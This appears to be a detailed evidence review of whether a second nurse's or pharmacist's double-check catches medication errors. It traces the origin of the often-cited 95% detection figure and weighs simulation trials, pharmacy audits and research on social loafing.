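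It is hard to tell what caused the difference. Westbrook and colleagues note that the study by Härkänen and colleagues did not define double-checking, but Koyama and colleagues, whose team included Westbrook, list it among the studies that described the check as independent. Perhaps Härkänen and colleagues used the word without saying what the nurses had to do. They also chose the factors in their model by stepwise regression, in which software tests many factors and keeps those most clearly associated with errors. This method tends to exaggerate the associations it keeps.

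Nurses gave the other 202 doses without a double-check. If they skipped it when the ward was busy, the rush could have caused both the missed checks and the errors. Westbrook and colleagues faced the same problem in Sydney, where they found a much weaker association between double-checking and errors for doses that required a double-check.

### Counts that cannot answer the question

Hospitals have far more error reports than trials, but Ramasamy and colleagues cite one error count that makes double-checking look useless and another that makes it look valuable. At a children's hospital in Glasgow, 130 of the 195 errors that staff reported between 1994 and 1999 had happened despite a double-check. In a Taiwanese study, nurses recalled 259 errors and said that a double-check had revealed 79 of them.

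Neither count includes doses given correctly. Glasgow staff had skipped the double-check in 58 of the 195 reported cases, and the records were unclear in seven. These figures don't show whether double-checking reduced errors, because that depends on how many of all doses staff double-checked. If they double-checked 90%, errors were about a quarter as common with a double-check as without one, but if they double-checked only half, errors were more than twice as common with one.

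The Glasgow hospital also began requiring two people to check every medicine before it left the pharmacy. Reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 a year (18 in the 22 months before the rule) to about six a year (21 in the 43 months after it). Alsulami and colleagues doubt the result because so few reports from a large hospital suggest that staff left many errors unreported.

Cochran and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring how many errors a check catches. Observers in 12 rural American hospitals recorded whether errors reached the patient. Nine of ten errors did where nurses used double-checks, 16 of 23 where one nurse checked, and four of 12 where nurses scanned barcodes. These samples are too small to show that double-checks are worse than single checks, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim in ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade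 Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019) that all seven comparisons favoured double-checking.

### Planting the errors

In a simulation, researchers can plant errors, so they know how many there are to find. Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated adult patient in an American training centre. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. The other 22 gave midazolam, a sedative that one nurse could check alone. The researchers planted two errors in each scenario, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

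| Planted error | Detected, single check | Detected, double-check | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

In the trial, pairs of nurses who double-checked caught every wrong drug vial, while nurses checking alone missed nearly half. But two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. People who cite the trial often give only the dose figures. Westbrook and colleagues do so, and add that most nurses in both groups missed the planted errors, which is true only of the wrong dose. ISMP calls the wrong vial a fairly straightforward error and the wrong dose a more complex one. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by comparing two names, but has to work out the correct dose to spot a wrong one.

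These percentages come from very few pairs. For the dose error, they are seven pairs out of 21 against two out of 22. For the wrong drug, the published percentage, odds ratio and interval all fit 11 pairs out of 11 against seven out of 13, so only about half of the 43 pairs seem to have counted towards that result. Both confidence intervals run from about 1, meaning no effect, to very large effects. This explains why Koyama and colleagues could classify the trial as showing "no significant association" and ISMP could cite it as support. Berdot and Sabatier, in *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, write that double-checks seem effective but ask for studies with more statistical power.

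The trial compared two drugs as well as two policies. Koyama and colleagues warn that nurses may be more inclined to double-check insulin than midazolam, regardless of policy. The results give this some support. If one nurse catches the dose error 9% of the time, two nurses checking completely independently should catch it about 17% of the time (1 − 0.91 × 0.91). The pairs caught it 33% of the time. With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but it could also mean that nurses are more careful with insulin.

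According to ISMP, the researchers also saw some pairs in which a more experienced second nurse talked an inexperienced first nurse out of acting on a suspected error. The redundancy argument overlooks that a second nurse can cancel a detection the first has already made. A nurse alone with the same doubt might have phoned the pharmacy. Koyama and colleagues attribute the first nurse's backing down to deference to authority, and nobody has measured how often it happens on a ward.

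Koyama and colleagues also report that pairs who checked independently found both planted errors more often than pairs who primed each other. Douglass and colleagues did not assign pairs to either kind of check, though, so the pairs who checked independently may simply have been better nurses.

### What the second nurse has to look at

In a Toronto simulation, White, Trbovich and colleagues (2010) kept the number of checkers the same and changed the checklist. They built a mock chemotherapy clinic in which actors played the patients and the first nurse, and ten nurses from the hospital's own chemotherapy unit took turns as the second checker. Each nurse checked 14 portable infusion pumps, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a redesigned one, while also looking after patients who interrupted her. The researchers planted 130 errors for each checklist.

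| Planted error | Detected, old checklist | Detected, new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label does not match the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Alsulami and colleagues calculate that nurses caught 51% of all errors with the old checklist and 59% with the new one. The patient-identity row accounts for most of that gain and is the only row with a statistically significant difference. The old form told nurses to compare the drug label with the patient's armband, but the instruction was at the top of the page and nurses often skipped it. The new form made the comparison an item to complete and specified checking the patient's name and record number. Although nurses now had to walk to the bedside, the whole check took no longer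 than before (an average of 1 minute 55 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds).

The new form also had a stop sign and a reminder to consider whether the order made sense given everything the nurse knew. Nurses using either form noticed none of the 30 orders that were wrong for the patient. Telling nurses exactly what to compare and where to find it seems to help, but a general reminder to think does not.

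*Independent double checks: Worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* (2019), an ISMP article, lists the rise from 15% to 80% among its evidence for double-checks. But everyone in the study was a second checker, so it shows how much the design of a check matters, not whether two people catch more errors than one. A second nurse adds little if neither nurse looks at the patient's armband, and a rough calculation suggests that improving the check can help more than adding a nurse. If each nurse catches 15% of wrong-patient errors, two checking independently would catch about 28%, while one nurse with the new form caught 80%.

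The comparison involved ten nurses at one hospital over a few hours, and they encountered far more errors than they would on an ordinary shift. Staff may pay less attention to a new checklist item once they have ticked it many times, and the researchers could not test for that. Even with the explicit item, nurses missed one in five wrong-patient errors.

Nurses in both simulations were weakest at catching errors that comparing labels cannot reveal. In the American trial, most pairs missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, and in Toronto nobody questioned an unsuitable order. The wrongly recorded weight in the invented morphine case is the same kind of error. A hospital worried about that mistake would probably gain more from a line on the form telling the nurse to weigh the child in kilograms and recalculate the dose than from a second nurse reading the same chart.

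## Where does the claim that a second check catches 95% of errors come from?

The claim comes from research from around 2000 that measured how well pharmacy staff find mistakes in medicines someone has already prepared. In at least some of that work, the researchers had planted the mistakes. Their result, about 95%, has since become a general figure for the share of errors a second person catches, on wards as well as in pharmacies.

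ISMP used the figure in its 2019 article defending double-checks. It wrote that numerous studies had shown independent double-checks to detect "up to 95% of errors", and calculated that a double-check could therefore cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. It listed these detection rates in support:

| Study | What the second person checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Facchinetti (1998) | Medicines dispensed by a pharmacy | 95% |
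| Grasha and colleagues (2001) | Medication carts and sample orders with planted errors | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues (2004) | Drugs given during anaesthesia | 58% |
| White and colleagues (2010) | The patient's identity before chemotherapy | 15% or 80%, depending on the checklist |
| Douglass and colleagues (2018) | Dose and vial in a simulated emergency | 33% (dose), 100% (vial) |

Both 95% rates come from pharmacy work, and ISMP's calculation depends on choosing them. With the 33% rate for wrong doses, the same 10% error rate would fall only to 6.7%.

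### A multiplication from 2003

The claim is at least 16 years older than that table. In *Double-Checking* (2003), David U, then president of ISMP's Canadian sister organisation, reprinted an article from ISMP's March 2003 newsletter. In that article, ISMP wrote that people find about 95% of mistakes when they check the work of others, citing the paper by Campbell and Facchinetti and a technical report by Anthony Grasha, a University of Cincinnati psychologist who studied pharmacy errors.

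ISMP then showed what this would mean for a pharmacy that gets 5% of its prescriptions wrong. If a checker misses 5% of those errors, the share of prescriptions that reach patients with an error is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In its 2019 table, however, ISMP lists a fall from 5% to 0.25% beside Campbell and Facchinetti's study, as a result of the double-check, so readers would naturally take it as a measurement. The two figures match the 2003 example exactly, so ISMP probably took them from that calculation.

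Others have repeated the calculation in different forms. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), ISMP Canada calculated in 2005 that independent double-checks would reduce a 5% error rate to 1 in 400, the same 0.25%. In August 2026, Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* still used a miss rate of one in twenty in its argument.

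The 2003 newsletter also describes an error that a second check missed. A pharmacist correctly calculated the volume of interferon for an infant, 0.068 mL, but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist independently got the same answer, but when he compared it with the entry, he misread the entry as 0.068, the number he already expected to see.

### What Grasha's pharmacists did

Published accounts of Grasha's research apply the 95% figure to different tasks. *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (Pharmacy Times, 2002) reports that when pharmacists stopped from time to time to check their own work, each further check found 95% of the errors that the previous one had missed. A year later, ISMP cited Grasha for 95% as the rate at which people find mistakes made by others. Grasha's laboratory may have measured both rates, since the title of the technical report refers to "delayed verification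 errors", but it would be a coincidence if they were the same. Pharmacy Times reported in 2003 that participants in a pharmacy simulation were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own.

That later column, Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003), describes the planted errors. Researchers put artificial errors into simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts, and checkers identified 93% to 97% of them. The 95% looks like the middle of that range. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could count exactly how many the checkers missed, which almost none of the ward studies could do. It is less certain whether the checkers worked separately from the people who had filled the orders. Pharmacy Times calls the procedure an independent double-check, but White and colleagues, who ran the Toronto chemotherapy simulation, noted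 that the frequently cited study behind the 93–97% gave no details of how the checks were done.

Other results from Grasha's research are hard to fit with a rate that high. Pharmacists who received feedback on their errors and set themselves goals improved their ability to detect and prevent errors by 103%, according to Pharmacy Times in 2002. Even those who aimed only to maintain their performance detected 22% more than a control group without feedback. A detection rate can't rise by 22% if it starts above 82%, or double if it starts above 50%. Perhaps the researchers counted the errors each pharmacist found, which could double if pharmacists checked more of their work. Otherwise, their detection rates started well below 95%.

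The same column also reports that periodic self-checks found 95% of the remaining errors but reduced errors by only 21%. Both figures can be true if pharmacists rechecked only a small part of what they dispensed. In that case, the 21% is more useful for judging patient safety, because it includes errors in work that nobody rechecked.

ISMP and Pharmacy Times also differ on fatigue. ISMP wrote in 2019 that workload and time on shift did not affect the 95% rate. In the 2002 account, pharmacists detected fewer mistakes the longer they worked continuously at one activity, and were more prone to error when work was slack because they grew bored and lost focus. The accounts may be compatible, because time on shift is different from time on one task. Grasha, Sean Reilley and John Schafer studied the question in a simulation, in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy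 Verification Task* (2002). ISMP's sentence doesn't show that a tired or bored checker still catches 95% of errors.

### What Campbell and Facchinetti tracked

Campbell and Facchinetti used process control charts, which graph a rate over time with limits for telling ordinary fluctuation from a real change. According to ISMP, the two researchers charted dispensing errors and the errors that an independent double-check detected. ISMP does not say who the checkers were or whether the researchers had planted the errors.

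ISMP credits Grasha with the test that planted errors in medication carts, but his report was about community pharmacies, which, unlike hospital pharmacies, don't normally fill carts. *Unit-Dose Drug Distribution Systems* describes the hospital routine, in which technicians put each patient's medicines into a labelled drawer and a pharmacist checks every drawer before the cart goes to the ward. So the cart experiment may be Campbell and Facchinetti's, and ISMP may have merged two studies into one row. In 2003, Pharmacy Times attributed the 93–97% to "studies", plural.

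It matters whether the errors were planted, because a pharmacy can count only the misses it knows about. If nobody planted the errors, a third person has to recheck the same work, and she will miss some too. Suppose a cart has 100 errors and the pharmacist finds 80. If the third person finds half of the remaining 20, the pharmacy knows of 90 errors and calculates a catch rate of 89%, when the true rate is 80%. Errors that are hard to see are the most likely to escape both people, so this method overstates the catch rate most for the errors the pharmacist is worst at catching.

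### Audits of finished work

Pharmacists have also rechecked ordinary prescriptions after they were filled. In one study, they found errors in 4.2% of 5,700 prescriptions picked at random from those awaiting collection, according to Pharmacy Times. In another, they compared 15,600 completed prescription forms with the computer labels attached to them and found discrepancies in 2.6%.

These figures cover only errors that got past the pharmacy, so they don't give a detection rate directly, but they can be used to test the 95% claim. If each of the 5,700 prescriptions had already had a check that caught 95% of errors, the remaining 4.2% error rate would be a twentieth of the original, and 84% of prescriptions would have been wrong before the check. The same calculation gives 52% for the second study. No working pharmacy makes mistakes that often. If the ordinary check caught half of the errors,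 the original rate in the first study would be 8.4%, which is more believable.

This conclusion might not hold if some of the prescriptions had no separate check because the pharmacist worked alone, or if the auditors counted trivial discrepancies that a checker would reasonably let pass. Trivial discrepancies can't account for all of the gap, though. Patient Safety Solutions reads the audits as showing that about half of the errors were potentially significant. Even counting only those, a check that catches 95% of errors would mean that about 42% of prescriptions in the first study started out with a potentially significant error.

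ISMP also lists the audit of 5,700 prescriptions in its 2019 table, but describes it as showing that double-checks identified "4.2% of errors not detected prior to dispensing". The 4.2% is actually a share of prescriptions, so it doesn't show that a second check finds one error in 24, as ISMP's wording implies. It also doesn't measure how many errors the auditors missed.

In the 2006 paper *How many hospital pharmacy medication dispensing errors go undetected?*, Cina, Gandhi, Churchill and colleagues found that pharmacists caught 79% of the naturally occurring errors staff made in filling medicines. They missed about one error in five, compared with the one in twenty implied by the 95% figure. Cart filling had the highest error rate, while first doses and controlled drugs had lower ones. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, suggests in its summary that volume may explain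 the difference. Staff filling a cart handle several medicines for each patient, in a different combination every time. The cart checks that produced the 95% figure involve the same kind of work, so a test cart with a few planted errors may poorly represent a full day's filling.

### Accuracy rates above 99%

Hospitals that wanted technicians to take over cart checking from pharmacists had to show that technicians were as good at it. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication cassettes* (Ambrose et al., 2002) compared the two groups. Pharmacists were accurate on 99.52% of doses (95% confidence interval 99.44% to 99.58%) and technicians on 99.89% (99.87% to 99.90%). The technicians had completed a closely supervised training programme and needed at least 99.8% accuracy to qualify as checkers.

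These rates are higher than 95%, but they measure accuracy, which is the share of all doses that the checker handled correctly, including the great majority that had nothing wrong with them. The error detection rate is the share of wrong doses that the checker caught. You can convert one to the other only if you know how many doses were wrong before the check. The table shows, with invented starting numbers, what the two accuracy rates would mean if every mistake by the checker was a missed error.

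| Wrong doses per 10,000 before the check | Errors caught at 99.52% accuracy | Errors caught at 99.89% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 77% |
| 100 | 52% | 89% |
| 500 | 90% | 98% |

In the first row, a pharmacist who approved every drawer without opening it would score 99.52%. Checkers can therefore have a high accuracy rate in a pharmacy that makes few errors, even if they catch none of those errors.

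The comparison between the groups is more informative. Pharmacists let wrong doses through about four times as often as the technicians (0.48% against 0.11%), despite their longer education. Checking a cart is mostly matching drugs to a list, and training and attention probably help with that more than knowing pharmacology does. But Ambrose and colleagues tested technicians who had qualified as checkers, so their result doesn't apply to technicians in general.

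### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference in detection rates comes from the kinds of errors. A planted error in a cart is usually visible to anyone who compares the drawer with the order. The Toronto nurses caught most wrong pump settings by the same kind of comparison, but none of the orders that were unsuitable for the patient. Detection rates also drop when whatever caused the first person's mistake is still in front of the second. Grasha told David U that removing such causes was the most important step in making double-checks work, and gave as examples computer screens that show decimal points badly, unclear letters and numbers, and poor contrast. A researcher who plants errors in neatly printed sample orders leaves those causes out.

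Errors are also much rarer in ordinary work than in tests. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (2022) reports that, before a pharmacy installed robots, its staff caught a dispensing error in 0.204% of 158,548 medications, or about one in 490. In the final period with the robots, they caught one in about 2,300. The Toronto researchers, by contrast, planted nearly two errors per pump. A checker who has just found a mistake has more reason to look for another than one who has passed two thousand correct items and learned to expect the next to be correct.

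Before the robots arrived, more than half of the errors that staff caught were wrong quantities, such as too few tablets in a packet, and only about one in eight was a wrong drug. A single detection rate for all these errors would mostly measure how well staff count tablets.

Staff at the same pharmacy could count only the errors they caught, so neither the 0.204% nor the later fall shows how many they missed. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, a study at an American state psychiatric hospital, shows how many errors can go unreported. Reviewers found 2,194 medication errors in the charts and records, while staff had reported nine.

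The 58% in ISMP's table has this problem. Jensen and colleagues reviewed drug errors in anaesthesia that had already come to light. ISMP calls a second person the most effective single measure in the study, at 58%, but its brief description doesn't make clear whether second checkers caught 58% of the errors or reviewers judged afterwards that they would have. In the first case, the true rate could be much lower. Suppose anaesthetists make 100 errors, a second person catches 29, someone notices another 21 later, and 50 go unnoticed. The review would show that the second person caught 29 out of 50, or 58%, when the true rate was 29%. In the second case, the 58% is an estimate by people who already knew what had gone wrong, which a checker on the day wouldn't know. So 58% looks more realistic than 95%, but it is the weaker measurement, because the researchers who planted errors at least knew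 how many there were.

### What the 95% is good for

The 95% figure is reasonable for a narrow case, when a trained person in a pharmacy compares a prepared medicine with its order, has been asked to look for mistakes, and can see everything needed to find them. These conditions all make mistakes easier to catch, so the figure is best read as an upper limit for ordinary checks. It supports having a second person check medication carts and chemotherapy in a pharmacy, where conditions are closest to those in the tests.

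The 95% figure does not give the share of errors that double-checking prevents on a ward. Patient Safety Solutions says double-checking reduces medication errors by about 30%, on the same page that repeats the 1 in 400 figure, and adds that supervisors in other industries miss 10% or more of the errors in the work they check. The 30% is lower partly because it accounts for errors made after the check and doses that nobody checked. Multiplying a ward's error rate by 5% ignores both and assumes that the first person's errors are no harder than average for the second person to see.

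Some errors are in things the second checker isn't asked to check. Lean Blog describes a nurse who verified everything she had been assigned, all of which was correct. The mistake was insulin in a syringe that nobody had asked her to look at, so the blog gives her chance of missing it as "one in one".

To measure how well its own checks work, a hospital would have to plant the kinds of errors it fears and count how many of each kind the checkers miss. This is fairly easy in a pharmacy, where someone can remove the wrong doses before the cart leaves. On a ward, the patient gets the dose within minutes of the second check. White and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory because they considered it unethical to run it in a working clinic.

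## Does a double-check work better when independence is enforced?

Enforcing independence improves double-checking in simulations, though the gain is modest and not everyone benefits. Two recent experiments from Johanna Westbrook's group at Macquarie University in Sydney required independent checking. In the first, two children's nurses checking separately caught more planted errors than one nurse alone, but the gain came from nurses with at least five years' experience. In the second, a rail-control exercise, pairs who checked separately did better than pairs who checked together.

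### Eighty-two nurses, two ways of checking

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues published the nursing trial in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026. They recruited 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulated sessions with two nurses in each. The nurses prepared and gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had hidden errors. For some sets, one nurse checked alone, and for others, the pair did an independent double-check, in which each nurse went through the five rights separately. In total, the nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error.

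Every pair worked under both conditions, so an unusually careful pair would raise the score for both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions so that tiredness or practice would not favour one of them, and randomised the medication sets so that neither would get the harder errors. The American simulation with insulin and midazolam lacked this protection.

| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double-check | Adjusted rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
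|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

In the first row, the independent double-check caught 77.7% of the errors present and the single check caught 66.3%, a difference of 11.4 percentage points, or about 11 errors per 100. The adjusted ratio of 1.11 is a relative figure. It means that the double-check caught 11% more errors than the single check after the statistical model allowed for other influences on detection. Eleven per cent of 66.3 is about 7, so on this estimate the double-check caught about 7 extra errors per 100, with a confidence interval from less than one to about 14. Without the adjustment, the ratio would be 77.7 ÷ 66.3, or 1.17.

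The nurses caught far fewer errors than defenders of the double-check have promised. If a second nurse caught 95% of what the first one missed, as ISMP's figure implies, the pairs would have caught about 98% of the errors. They caught 77.7%, even though the researchers had made them check independently.

### Why experience may matter

Experienced nurses caught 19 more errors per 100 when they double-checked independently. Among nurses with less than five years of clinical experience, the detection rate fell by six percentage points, but the adjusted ratio of 0.98 is close to no difference and its interval is wide. Judging by the width of the intervals, this group faced only about 100 errors under each condition. The data are compatible with a double-check that catches anywhere from 14% fewer errors than one of these nurses alone to 11% more, which is the average benefit for all nurses. The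 trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit for less experienced nurses, but it makes a large one unlikely.

The difference between the two groups is better supported than the result for early-career nurses alone. Dividing 1.26 by 0.98 gives 1.29, with a plausible range of about 1.07 to 1.54 based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. That range excludes 1, so the double-check probably did help experienced nurses more. The calculation treats the groups as separate, which is not quite right if some pairs had one nurse from each. The five-year split is also only a convenient cutoff, and nurses' checking is unlikely to change abruptly at that point.

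The oddest result is that early-career nurses working alone did better than experienced ones, 73.0% (confidence interval 63.6% to 80.7%) against 63.2% (56.5% to 69.4%). Westbrook writes in Hospital + Healthcare that the early-career nurses detected significantly more errors. The intervals overlap, and a simple test based on them falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so her statement may rest on an adjusted comparison. If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Experienced nurses may have come to rely on recognising a familiar dose, and skip steps that newer nurses still work through. Or newer nurses may be more at home in a simulation because they trained in one more recently, in which case the difference wouldn't matter on a ward.

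Nurses who miss more errors when checking alone also have more to gain from a colleague's check. Experienced nurses checking alone missed about 37 errors in every 100, which explains some of their larger gain. It can't explain why early-career nurses gained nothing, because they still left 27 in every 100 for a colleague to find.

### Checking less carefully when a colleague comes next

Part of the answer may be social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Westbrook and colleagues looked for it by comparing each nurse's detection rate as the only checker with the same nurse's rate as the first checker in an independent double-check. If knowing that a colleague would check afterwards made no difference, the two rates should be about the same.

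Early-career nurses detected 26.0% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers. If they caught 73.0% alone, they caught about 58% as first checkers, roughly a fifth fewer. (This 26% is unrelated to the 1.26 in the table, which is the gain that experienced nurses got from a second check.) *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier laboratory experiments with a similar result, in which people cross-checked an automated system in a chemical plant less often as a team of two than alone.

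The result shows a limit of independence, which protects against priming but not against loafing. Even if the two nurses say nothing to each other about the medicine, the first can still know that a second check is coming and ease off.

Loafing may not explain the whole drop. Most of these nurses told the researchers that independent double-checking was not their routine practice. A nurse concentrating on an unfamiliar procedure, and on not revealing anything to her colleague, may have less attention for the vial, which would also lower her score as first checker. This effect might be strongest in early-career nurses.

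Westbrook describes the effect differently in Hospital + Healthcare, writing that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". Read literally, that contradicts the trial's main result that pairs doing independent double-checks caught more errors than nurses alone. Westbrook's statement makes sense if it refers to each nurse's own performance as first checker, averaged over all nurses in the trial.

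The numbers fit that interpretation. A 10% fall from 66.3% gives a first-checker rate of about 60%. The overall rates in the table imply that early-career nurses accounted for about three in ten of the errors. If their rate fell from 73% to 58%, the experienced nurses' rate would have fallen only from 63% to about 60%. On this reading, loafing was mostly a problem among early-career nurses, while experienced first checkers did almost as well as they did alone, and their pairs' gain came from the second nurse. This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages, and the researchers' adjusted models may give somewhat different figures.

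The article reports the benefit for experienced nurses but leaves out the overall result, so someone who read only the article could easily conclude that two nurses find fewer errors than one. Westbrook also has a stake in the matter. According to Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*, Australia's Medical Research Future Fund has awarded her $5 million for a programme described there as a move "from double-checking to Safe-Check". Her stake is no reason to doubt the trial's data, but it is a reason to take the results from the paper's figures rather than from a summary written to argue for a policy.

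### The price in minutes

Independent double-checks took an average of 4.96 minutes longer per medication set than single checks (95% confidence interval 2.10 to 7.83). This can't be compared directly with the 6.4 minutes that observers timed on the Sydney wards, because that was the second nurse's time for one dose, and a set could include several doses.

Whether five minutes is a lot depends on how many errors there are to find. Assuming four doses per set, the trial's rate of 55 errors per 100 doses would mean 2.2 errors per set. The double-check would catch an average of about 0.25 more errors per set than one nurse would, so each additional error caught would take about 20 minutes of extra time.

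Errors are rarer in most ordinary work. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, the protocol for a British hospital study, cite estimates that about 35% of intravenous doses and 5.6% of oral doses contain an error. With the same four-dose sets and the same gain in detection, catching each additional error would take about half an hour for intravenous doses and more than three hours for oral ones. These figures are rough, but the ratio doesn't depend on how many doses a set contains. It suggests that an hour of independent checking would catch about six times as many additional errors in intravenous doses as in oral ones, provided that nurses find both kinds of error equally easy to see.

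Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly considered independent double-checks unfeasible on busy wards. Zhao and colleagues collected obstacles from ward studies, such as interruptions and the lack of a second nurse, but these were largely absent from the simulation, where the second nurse was already in the session. The extra five minutes therefore excludes the time spent finding a colleague, who on a ward can be pulled away from her own patient.

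### Pairs at a rail-control desk

The nursing trial added a second person and had the two check separately, so either change could explain why the double-check did better. Westbrook describes the trial as the first to test whether independence improves error detection, but isolating the effect of independence would require a third group in which two nurses check together and talk.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared independent checking with collaborative checking, in which partners work through the check together. Collaborative checking is the rail equivalent of the primed double-check that most nurses did on the Sydney wards. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs on a 32-minute simulation, where their main job was to spot trains on the wrong route. Independent pairs identified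 misrouted trains more accurately.

Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine several. The same was true of nurses in the Toronto chemotherapy simulation. An independent second person may help with both kinds of error, but errors that take analysis to catch probably still get through more often.

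McMullan and colleagues also interrupted the participants and found no association between interruptions and performance. This result is compatible with the Derby nurses' complaints about interruptions, which concern a different problem. In the rail task, people had to finish the check, so an interruption could only make them less accurate. On a ward, a nurse who is called away may return to find her colleague gone and give the dose without a second check. The experiment also lasted only half an hour, much less than a shift.

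The finding matters because most earlier research compared pairs with single checkers. Fylan and colleagues cite a 2023 review of high-risk industries, including aviation and chemical processing, which found that two people detected no more errors than one. If a second person's usefulness depends on independence, the way people in those studies divided the work might explain some of the disappointing results. The rail experiment is compatible with that idea but cannot confirm it, because it had no single checkers to compare with the pairs.

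### Three comparisons that don't quite join up

Together, the experiments and the observations on the Sydney wards compare each of the three kinds of check with the other two, but no study included all three in large enough numbers to analyse.

| Study | Single check | Two people together (primed) | Two people separately (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing trial, simulated | Yes | No | Yes |
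| Rail experiment, simulated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney ward observations | Yes | Yes | Too few to analyse |

Independent checks did better than single checks in the nursing trial and better than collaborative checks in the rail experiment. On the Sydney wards, primed checks did no better than single ones. Together, these results suggest that independence matters, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole benefit of a second nurse. The three comparisons involve different tasks and different errors, and the Sydney result was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit from primed checks.

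In a hospital that already requires double-checks, nurses mostly do primed ones, so the hospital needs to know how many more errors they would catch if it managed to make the checks independent. The rail experiment comes closest to testing this, but it didn't involve medicines. The nursing trial did, but it tested the benefit of replacing single checks with independent double-checks.

Neither experiment can show how well enforced independence would work on a ward, mainly because the researchers enforced it themselves. In Sydney, where a written rule required independent checks, only 1% of the doses it covered received one. If those checks had brought the same gain as in the trial and the primed ones had brought none, the wards would have caught about one more error for every 1,000 present. A hospital would get most of the trial's benefit only if most of its checks were independent, and no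 published programme has shown that a hospital can achieve this.

The nurses in the trial were also taking part in a study of error detection, so they could expect errors. The researchers planted errors they knew a careful nurse could find. Neither simulation included other patients who had to wait while two people did a task that one could do. Fylan and colleagues list delays to time-critical medicines among the possible harms of double-checking, and a simulation that scores only detected errors does not measure those delays.

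The next ward evidence will probably come from Britain, where Fylan and colleagues are planning a 12-month study in six clinical services at three National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Single-checking will become the default, and the electronic medicines system will no longer prompt for a second signature. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change. This first stage is not randomised and is meant to show whether the change and the measurements are workable. A later randomised trial would compare single checks with double-checks as nurses do them now, which are rarely independent.

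Under the plan, newly qualified nurses will be encouraged to use what the protocol calls a supported single check, in which the nurse prepares and checks the medicine herself and asks a colleague only about a specific point, such as a hard calculation. In the simulation trial, early-career nurses found more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A supported check would leave them responsible for the whole check, so it might avoid that drop in errors found. But the colleague could hear the nurse's figure before working out her own, which is the priming that an independent check is supposed to prevent.

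## Why do people relax when someone else is also checking?

Psychologists have measured two causes. People put in less effort when nobody will know which of them missed an error, and they look less hard at work that someone reliable has already approved. In laboratory experiments, people kept up their effort if they expected individual feedback or could not see what their partner had decided. A double-check can also fail when both people are trying. A checker may see what she expects to see, go through a familiar routine without absorbing it, or defer to a senior colleague. Most of the evidence for those failures comes from accident reports and interviews, which can't show how common they are.

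### When nobody will know who missed the error

People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, psychologists find more of this social loafing when nobody can tell individual contributions apart, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do the same thing. Two competent nurses who make the same check and sign the same record often meet all these conditions.

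*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether people loaf when they share a checking task. At the Technische Universität Berlin, 36 people, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They calculated chemical orders, adjusted coolant valves, and monitored an automated system that reported on the state of the reaction chambers. To verify one of its 144 reports, a participant had to click open two readings. The researchers told some participants that they were working alone, and told the others that the person at the next desk was responsible for the same reports and that only the pair's joint result would count.

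People who worked alone fully verified 112 reports on average, and people with a partner verified 85, or 25% fewer. Together, the partners covered 125, counting any report that either had checked. Two people who each checked 112 reports, chosen independently, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the gain expected from a second person. Cymek and colleagues conclude that it cancelled the gain entirely, because 125 was not significantly different from 112 (p = 0.18). With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

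The gap grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs' lead came mostly from the first two of twelve blocks. The automated system never made a mistake, so no check found an error, and most checks on a ward don't either. Participants with partners rated their motivation and performance about as highly as those working alone did, so asking people whether they are slacking is unlikely to reveal it.

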